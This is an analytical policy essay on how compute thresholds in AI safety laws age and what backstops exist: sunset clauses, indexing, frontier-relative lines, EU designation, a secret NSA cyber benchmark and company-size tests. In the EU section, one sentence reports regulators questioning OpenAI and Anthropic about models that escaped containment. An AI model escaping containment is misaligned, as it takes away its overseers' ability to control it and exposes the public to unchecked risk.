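| August 2001 to August 2018 | Emergency powers |

The deadline did not produce agreement even when a new bill had broad support. In 1999 a Senate committee approved a rewrite by 20 votes to 0, but the full Senate never took it up because several senators had security concerns. The Senate passed a similar bill by 85 to 14 in September 2001, but the House version went no further after one committee attached 35 amendments in August 2001 and another amended it again in March 2002. Fergusson (2003), in *The Export Administration Act*, attributes the difficulty partly to continuing tension between national security and commercial interests. In 2018 Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, without an expiry date.

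Controls continued throughout because presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, and they declared the lapse itself an emergency. In February 2001, Bush sent Congress the final report on the emergency his predecessor had declared in 1994 (Bush, 2001, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency*). He declared another that August, and the White House's *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* (2002) was one of the six-monthly updates that followed.

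Emergency powers were an imperfect substitute. According to the Congressional Research Service, enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals to do their jobs. The emergency law had no explicit provision to keep companies' licence applications confidential, and its penalties were much lower until Congress raised them in 2007. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) calls the emergency law "a poor instrument" for maintaining controls indefinitely.

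Even so, officials announced six increases in computer export limits from October 1995 to January 2002, five of them while the act was not in force. The expiry date neither ended the controls nor forced Congress to improve them. Emergency powers probably helped to prolong the deadlock by reducing the consequences of missing the deadline.

An AI safety law might not have such a backup. The emergency law concerns foreign threats and transactions, so it would be a poor basis for requiring an American company to test a model it trains at home. If the AI law lapsed for a year, developers could train and release models without notifying anyone. Regulators might also lose the legal basis for protecting the confidential compute figures they already held.

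In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee adopted a milder sunset for its export bill. The President's authority would end on 30 September 2004 unless he reported to Congress on how the controls were working and either proposed reforms or certified that none were needed. The President could therefore keep the law in force by reviewing it, even if Congress was deadlocked. He could treat the certification as a formality, but Congress would at least have a written assessment to challenge.

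### Who gains from delay

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the renewal of a temporary policy depends on the permanent policy that would replace it and on whether certain key legislators could accept that replacement, not on the temporary policy itself.

Suppose a threshold of 10^25 is about to expire, and two groups of legislators can each block a bill. One group wants 10^24. The other wants 10^26 but would be content with no rule. If the rule lapses by default, the second group can wait, and the first will probably have to accept 10^26 to keep any rule at all. If the threshold falls to 10^24 by default, the first group can wait, and the second has to offer something in return for a higher threshold.

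| If legislators do nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| The rule lapses | Developers, and legislators who prefer no rule |
| The old number stays, in a law about a fixed danger | Developers whose better methods keep capable models below it |
| The old number stays, in a law about the most advanced models | Supporters of broad coverage, since more ordinary models cross it each year |
| A stricter number applies | Supporters of strict rules |

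Most existing compute rules keep their existing threshold unless someone revises it. For a law like California's, this favours people who want a weaker rule, because the rule weakens as training methods improve, without their having to do anything.

A stricter default would leave it to developers to ask for a change, and they are usually well organised and quick to ask, as computer makers were about the export limits. A developer facing an automatic cut from 10^25 to 10^24 would have good reason to bring legislators evidence that the lower threshold was unnecessary.

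A stricter default may not make legislators agree. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that neither party wanted, to force itself to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It didn't agree, and the cuts began in 2013. A stricter default therefore has to be a number that regulators could enforce and developers could tolerate for years. Legislators can also avoid a harsh default by passing a short extension each time, which would bring back routine renewal.

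Letting the duties lapse is the worst of these defaults for a safety rule, unless legislators think having no rule is safer than having an outdated one. That could be true of a ban that stopped useful work, but it is hard to believe of a duty to notify and test.

### Letting a formula move the number

Indexing a threshold to a published statistic avoids the bargaining. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government before large mergers, so its threshold, like most compute thresholds, starts a review. The main deal-size threshold stayed at $15 million for more than twenty years. Congress raised it to $50 million in 2000 and had the Federal Trade Commission adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million, despite slight falls in 2010 and 2021 after the economy had shrunk.

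The system works with little dispute because the government already calculates the statistic for other purposes, no single company can move it much, and the commission has no discretion in applying the formula. The adjustment keeps the threshold in proportion to the economy, but it doesn't show whether deals of that size are still the ones most likely to harm competition.

Legislators could keep small companies exempt by indexing a compute threshold to the price of computation. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, the threshold would have to rise about 1.4-fold a year to represent the same spending. A threshold of 10^26 would reach about 2.7 × 10^26 after three years. That would address David Sacks's worry about startups, but a law aimed at a fixed level of danger would need the threshold to fall.

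### A line at a tenth of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold covers models whose training compute is close to that of the largest known training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning describe how a regulator might use one. At the start of each three-month period, it would identify the largest model so far. Extra duties would apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute. Developers would know the threshold for the whole period, although a long training run could span several periods.

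Suppose the largest training run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, the low end of the range Kumar and Manning cite. Suppose also that a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP at the start, and that better methods cut this by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Threshold at a tenth | Compute needed for the ability | Threshold divided by compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
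| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

The moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, since Kumar and Manning forecast that it would catch roughly 15 new models a year. Setting it at about a third of the largest training run would catch 6 to 8 a year, and setting it at about a thirtieth would catch 20 to 24. The moving threshold also suits the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

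But the same threshold would not work in a law about a fixed danger. In year three, a company could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 times the original threshold, and have no duties. With that year's better methods, the model would match one trained with 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP using year-zero methods, more than 50 times the largest run in year zero. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

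The steady count is also less certain than it looks, because it follows partly from their assumptions. They divide each year's compute among models in past proportions, and they draw the largest model's share of the total from the same range each year from 2025 to 2028. This keeps the number of models near the top roughly constant however fast compute grows.

The actual count varied more, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, the method gives a median of 31, about twice the later forecasts, because the largest model in the data used only about a tenth of the year's training compute. If the largest runs stop growing while other companies catch up, a relative threshold will cover more and more models, just as a fixed one does.

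The threshold also depends on a single figure, which may be secret or wrong. If the outside estimate of almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 was ten times too high, a regulator relying on it would set the threshold at 4 × 10^26 instead of 4 × 10^25 and miss every model in between. A company could also exempt its smaller models by training one enormous one. Using the third-largest run, or an average of the largest five, would make such errors less damaging. Confidential reports from developers would also help. Because the threshold follows the largest run to date, it can never fall, even in response to later evidence about better methods.

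### Indexing downward

To keep covering a fixed ability, an index has to fall as methods improve. One formula would be

new threshold = old threshold × (C now / C before)

Here C is the least compute any known model has used to reach a chosen score on a chosen set of tests. If the threshold is 10^25 and C falls from 4 × 10^24 to 10^24 in a year, the new threshold is 2.5 × 10^24.

Al Ramiah and colleagues support adjusting the compute threshold this way, and suggest regular expert panel meetings as a simpler method. They reject capability tests as the main trigger for a halt because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, but they think a broad set of tests could show how far to move the threshold. They leave open which tests to use, and they want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

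The choice of measurement could matter more than anything else in the law. If a threshold of 10^25 fell in line with estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency, after two years it would be 1.1 × 10^24 under the lowest of the main estimates (threefold a year) and 2.8 × 10^21 under the highest (60-fold a year). The lower threshold would cover models far smaller than those the EU treats as general-purpose. Merger law can adjust its thresholds by formula because everyone accepts the published figure for national output, but no official body publishes an equivalent figure for algorithmic efficiency.

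Developers could also influence the threshold. A company that reaches the chosen score with very little compute would lower the threshold it faces by publishing its compute total, so it has a reason not to publish. Its model might also be below the threshold, where nobody has to report. An index would therefore need a legal duty to report compute at levels well below the threshold, and a minimum below which the threshold could not fall without a vote.

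Legislators could avoid the measurement by writing a rate into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold will be off by a factor of (g / 3)^t after t years. At a true rate of six, it would be 8 times too high after three years, while a fixed number would be 216 times too high. At a true rate of two, it would be about 3.4 times too low, while a fixed number would be 8 times too high. The schedule has the smaller error when the true rate is above about 1.7, the square root of three. All the main central estimates are above 1.7, though some of their ranges reach down to 1, which would mean no improvement.

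### Steady trends and sudden breaks

Schedules and indexes handle a steady trend well because they make the same kind of adjustment every year, but they handle a break much worse. Suppose the threefold schedule is exactly right until a new training method cuts the compute needed tenfold at once. The threshold is then ten times too high, and it stays that way because the schedule still divides by three each year.

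A frontier-relative threshold could move in the wrong direction after the same discovery. If developers used the method to train larger models, the threshold would rise while the compute needed for the dangerous ability fell. An index based on measured efficiency would adjust correctly, but only after someone had trained a model with the new method and regulators had learned how much compute it took. None of these formulas could work if training compute became a poor measure altogether, for example because most of a model's ability came from the compute its users devoted to running it.

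Expiry dates suit breaks better because legislators can change anything at renewal, including the quantity the rule uses. But they are slow. If a break is equally likely at any time during a three-year term, the average wait until expiry is 18 months. A one-year term would cut that to six months, but legislators would probably start renewing the rule without much thought.

A law could use a schedule to follow the trend and an expiry date to handle breaks in it. For instance, it could divide the threshold by three every January and let the schedule expire after three years while developers' duties continue. If legislators then failed to agree on a new schedule, the threshold could drop once more, to a stated minimum, and stay there. Developers would have a reason to ask for a new schedule, and nobody could end the safety rule by waiting for it to expire.

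## What catches the models an outdated threshold misses?

A compute threshold will sometimes be wrong, however often legislators adjust it. Regulators can limit the damage if they can also assign duties in other ways, such as by designating individual models, testing what models can do or looking at company size. If these methods work well, a law will still reach the models it is meant for even if the relation between compute and capability is less stable.

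### Designating a model below the EU's line

The EU's legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, regardless of its compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting that test or of learning that it will. A company that matches the world's best models with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP must therefore report itself. But the company has to judge its own model, and the Commission has not yet used its power to add official benchmarks to the test. A company that wants to avoid the duties can easily decide that its model is slightly behind the best.

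The Commission can also act without the provider, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. An alert works like this:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the test for systemic risk.
2. A majority of the panel's members vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules. With all 60 seats filled, that takes 31 votes.
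3. The panel sends the AI Office its reasons, the facts and the provider's point of contact. It can include information that it gathered itself.
4. The AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. It may then ask the company for information or for access to the model.
5. The Commission decides whether to designate the model.

The European Commission's *Article 90*, which governs alerts, leaves the fourth step to the Commission's discretion, and Article 52 does the same for the fifth, so the Commission doesn't have to act even if the panel votes 60 to 0.

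The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether to designate a model below the threshold, and it can update them by delegated act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The rest cover test results, including how autonomously the model can work and what tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. Most of the early criteria measure size, so a model that is below the threshold because its developer is efficient will look unremarkable on them, and the case for designating it has to come from the later ones. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

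Designation also has gaps. It applies only to general-purpose models, so it excludes even a dangerous model that is specialised for designing proteins. The Commission must also find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model that could help someone make a weapon, but is two years behind the best in general ability, might not qualify unless a great many people used it. California would need different criteria because its concern is deaths and damage.

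Designation is also likely to come late. A company that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission before it finishes training, but the panel needs facts about a model and will often have none until the model is on sale.

### Whether the Commission has used the power

An unofficial web page claims that the Commission designated a model in May 2026, but the Commission's own publications give this little support. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it does not appear to have published one. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions and requests for information, but no designation or alert. The Commission appointed the panel only in June, so a designation in May could not have followed an alert from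 the panel. The Commission would have had to act on its own initiative, and it would probably have officially announced its first use of that power.

The panel's early work has been on companies that any sensible threshold would cover. It contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. In November, its members were still deciding what to work on first. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, the panel's responsibilities include model classification, so it may turn to smaller models later.

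The AI Office also tends to focus on companies it already knows. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", and it mainly holds them with companies that have told it about their models. A developer that has never done so is unlikely to be included.

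### Arguing a model out

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. A provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with mediocre test scores therefore has a much better case than one at 10^26 with the same scores. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

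Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The article has no equivalent for a provider whose model is in the class because of its compute and whose arguments failed. This is odd, because these providers' cases get stronger as the threshold ages and models that were near the frontier at release become ordinary.

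The procedure for contesting a classification was built for exceptions, but an outdated threshold produces many ordinary cases. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 35 of the new models above 10^25 in 2028 will be well behind the leaders. If all their providers contest the classification, the Commission will have to judge nearly three cases a month, each on its own facts, which would be more work than raising the threshold.

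### A test that developers cannot see

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains no compute figure that could become outdated. The order, published in the Federal Register, gives a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

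The benchmark has advantages over an operation count. It measures a model's hacking ability even if the model learned from a larger model's outputs or through a very efficient training method. If the testers let a model work on each problem for a long time, the score also reflects run-time compute, which the training total omits. Because the questions are secret, developers cannot tune a model to them. The NSA can also change its threshold in an afternoon, while the European Commission needs months to change its threshold of 10^25 operations.

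The order largely gives up the predictability that made compute attractive. Under a compute rule, a company about to spend $100 million on a training run knows its legal position before it starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also argues that a developer is less likely to cross a compute threshold by mistake than a capability threshold. Under the order, the company can ask the government about a model still in development, but it can't work out the answer for itself. Even afterwards, according to Breaking Defense (2026), the NSA may or may not tell it the result.

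There is also no obvious way to appeal, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He also pointed out that only the second stage is voluntary, because a company can refuse to hand over its model early but can't refuse the label. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says that industry helps to design the voluntary programme while the benchmark stays secret.

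These objections would be enough to reject a test that triggered heavy legal duties. They matter less here because the order rules out any licensing requirement. But the label could matter more than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. If officials take such steps against models because of their scores, developers will have good reason to want to see the benchmark.

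The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The NSA can test a model that is on sale, but it needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased one. It also has to decide which models are worth testing, and the order contains no rule for this. NSA officials will probably start with the biggest companies and the biggest models, which would be an informal version of the proxies that legislators write into law. Their proxy would be easier to change, but outsiders wouldn't be able to check it.

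### Judging the company

Revenue and research spending are easy to measure and do not depend on how much ability a FLOP produces. But as current laws use them, they cannot catch a model that the compute threshold misses. California's revenue test applies only to developers of very large models, as do the revenue and research-spending tests in Anthropic's framework, according to Baker Botts. These tests can therefore only narrow the group of companies that the compute threshold already covers.

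A company test would catch more models only if it applied on its own. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for roughly this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would have legislators regulate the large companies at the frontier, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research. Besides the weakness of compute as a proxy, they argue that much of what worries people happens before any model is on sale, or between models, for example when a company's secrets are stolen or when it uses an unreleased system in its own research. A rule about how a company runs its laboratory can cover all these risks, which rules attached to each finished model handle badly.

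The argument is strong for the companies it is about. GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's duties would have been the same under a test of research spending. Such a test also counts the work on better methods that makes compute thresholds outdated. Spending is a better test than revenue. A new laboratory spending $2 billion of investors' money on research, with no product, would be covered by a $1 billion spending test but not by any revenue test.

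The obvious objection is that a small developer may reach a dangerous ability. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year and chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate, an ability that now takes about $3 million of rented chips (a run of 10^25) will cost under $200,000 in two years. That excludes salaries and failed experiments, but a startup or a university department could still afford it, and neither comes near $500 million in revenue.

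Defenders of company tests can reply that a small developer will usually be catching up with what a large one has already done, so regulators will know what to look for. I think that warning is useful, since knowing that a model somewhere can probably help with a biological weapon lets governments prepare hospitals and screen DNA orders, but it puts no duties on the people who built the model. A fixed compute threshold does little better, because the small developer would fall below that too.

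### Dropping FLOP limits altogether

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued in public about whether to drop FLOP limits. The dispute goes back to 2024, when Governor Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on its actual risks. Transformer, in an article linked in the exchange, replied to Newsom that thresholds are the best tool available for reducing the burden of regulation. Thresholds are meant to exempt almost everyone, whereas assessing every system's actual risks would require evaluating every developer, including a graduate student with a small model.

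Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He borrows the writer Scott's idea that governments simplify a complicated world so that they can administer it. Revolutionary France, for instance, replaced many local measures with standard units such as the kilogram. Ball sees compute thresholds as the same kind of simplification, and he adds that developers who are short of chips have strong reason to get more out of the ones they have.

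Training with 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model every year, whereas a kilogram of wheat feeds as many people now as it did in 1800.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to experts. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided over what role training compute should play.

### How much error the other devices absorb

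The four approaches fail in different cases, which three hypothetical developers illustrate. The first is a large, efficient company whose model matches the world's best and took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The second is a startup whose model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and is very good at hacking but otherwise ordinary. The third is a large company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model.

| Device | Efficient large company | Startup with a hacking model | Large company, mediocre model |
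|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 alone | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| The same, with EU designation and rebuttal | Caught if the Commission notices | Probably missed | Flagged, then perhaps released |
| Secret cyber benchmark | Caught if the NSA tests it and it hacks well | Caught if the NSA tests it | Left out |
| Company test alone | Caught | Missed | Flagged |
| Compute and company tests together | Missed | Missed | Flagged |

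A threshold can be less accurate if something else finds part of what it misses. Let T be the share of worrying models that legislators want caught, and d the share of the threshold's misses that other devices find. The threshold itself then has to catch at least

(T − d) / (1 − d)

If T is 80%, a compute threshold used alone has to catch 80% of the relevant models. If designation finds half of the models the threshold misses, the threshold only has to catch 60%. In the earlier invented example, the threshold's catch rate had fallen to exactly 60% by the second year, so designation that effective would still have brought the total to 80%.

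However, officials testing at random that year would have to examine 55 of the 110 models below the threshold to expect to find five of the 10 worrying ones. They could do much better by starting with the models that score well on public tests, though this would tend to miss specialists like the startup in the table.

The share of missed models that the office can catch also shrinks as the threshold ages. If the office has the staff to find and designate five models a year, it can catch half of them when the threshold misses 10, but only a fifth when it misses 25. The threshold would then have to catch 75% by itself, when it has become less able to. Suppose the backstop lets legislators tolerate a threshold 30 times too high instead of 10 times. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that lengthens the threshold's useful life from 2.1 years to 3.1. If it falls sixfold, the useful life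 goes from 1.3 years to 1.9. The extra time could determine whether the European Commission's procedure keeps up, but someone still has to revise the threshold.

Designations could also make it quicker to revise the threshold. Each one documents a model that the threshold should have caught but didn't, which is evidence regulators otherwise lack. If the Commission designated four models in a year, all between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, it would have a reason to lower the threshold and a fair idea of how far.

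So for most purposes these devices make errors in the compute threshold less harmful but don't replace it. Designation and testing both need someone to decide which models to examine, and neither reliably gives notice before a model exists. The company test, however, could replace the threshold for some developers. If a law covered every general-purpose model from any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever the model's compute, legislators could drop the threshold for those companies and lose only an early count of their training runs, which a reporting duty could supply.

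They would then need the compute threshold only for everyone else, and 10^25 or 10^26 would be a strange choice there. Few small developers train models that large, and the ones to worry about no longer need that much compute.
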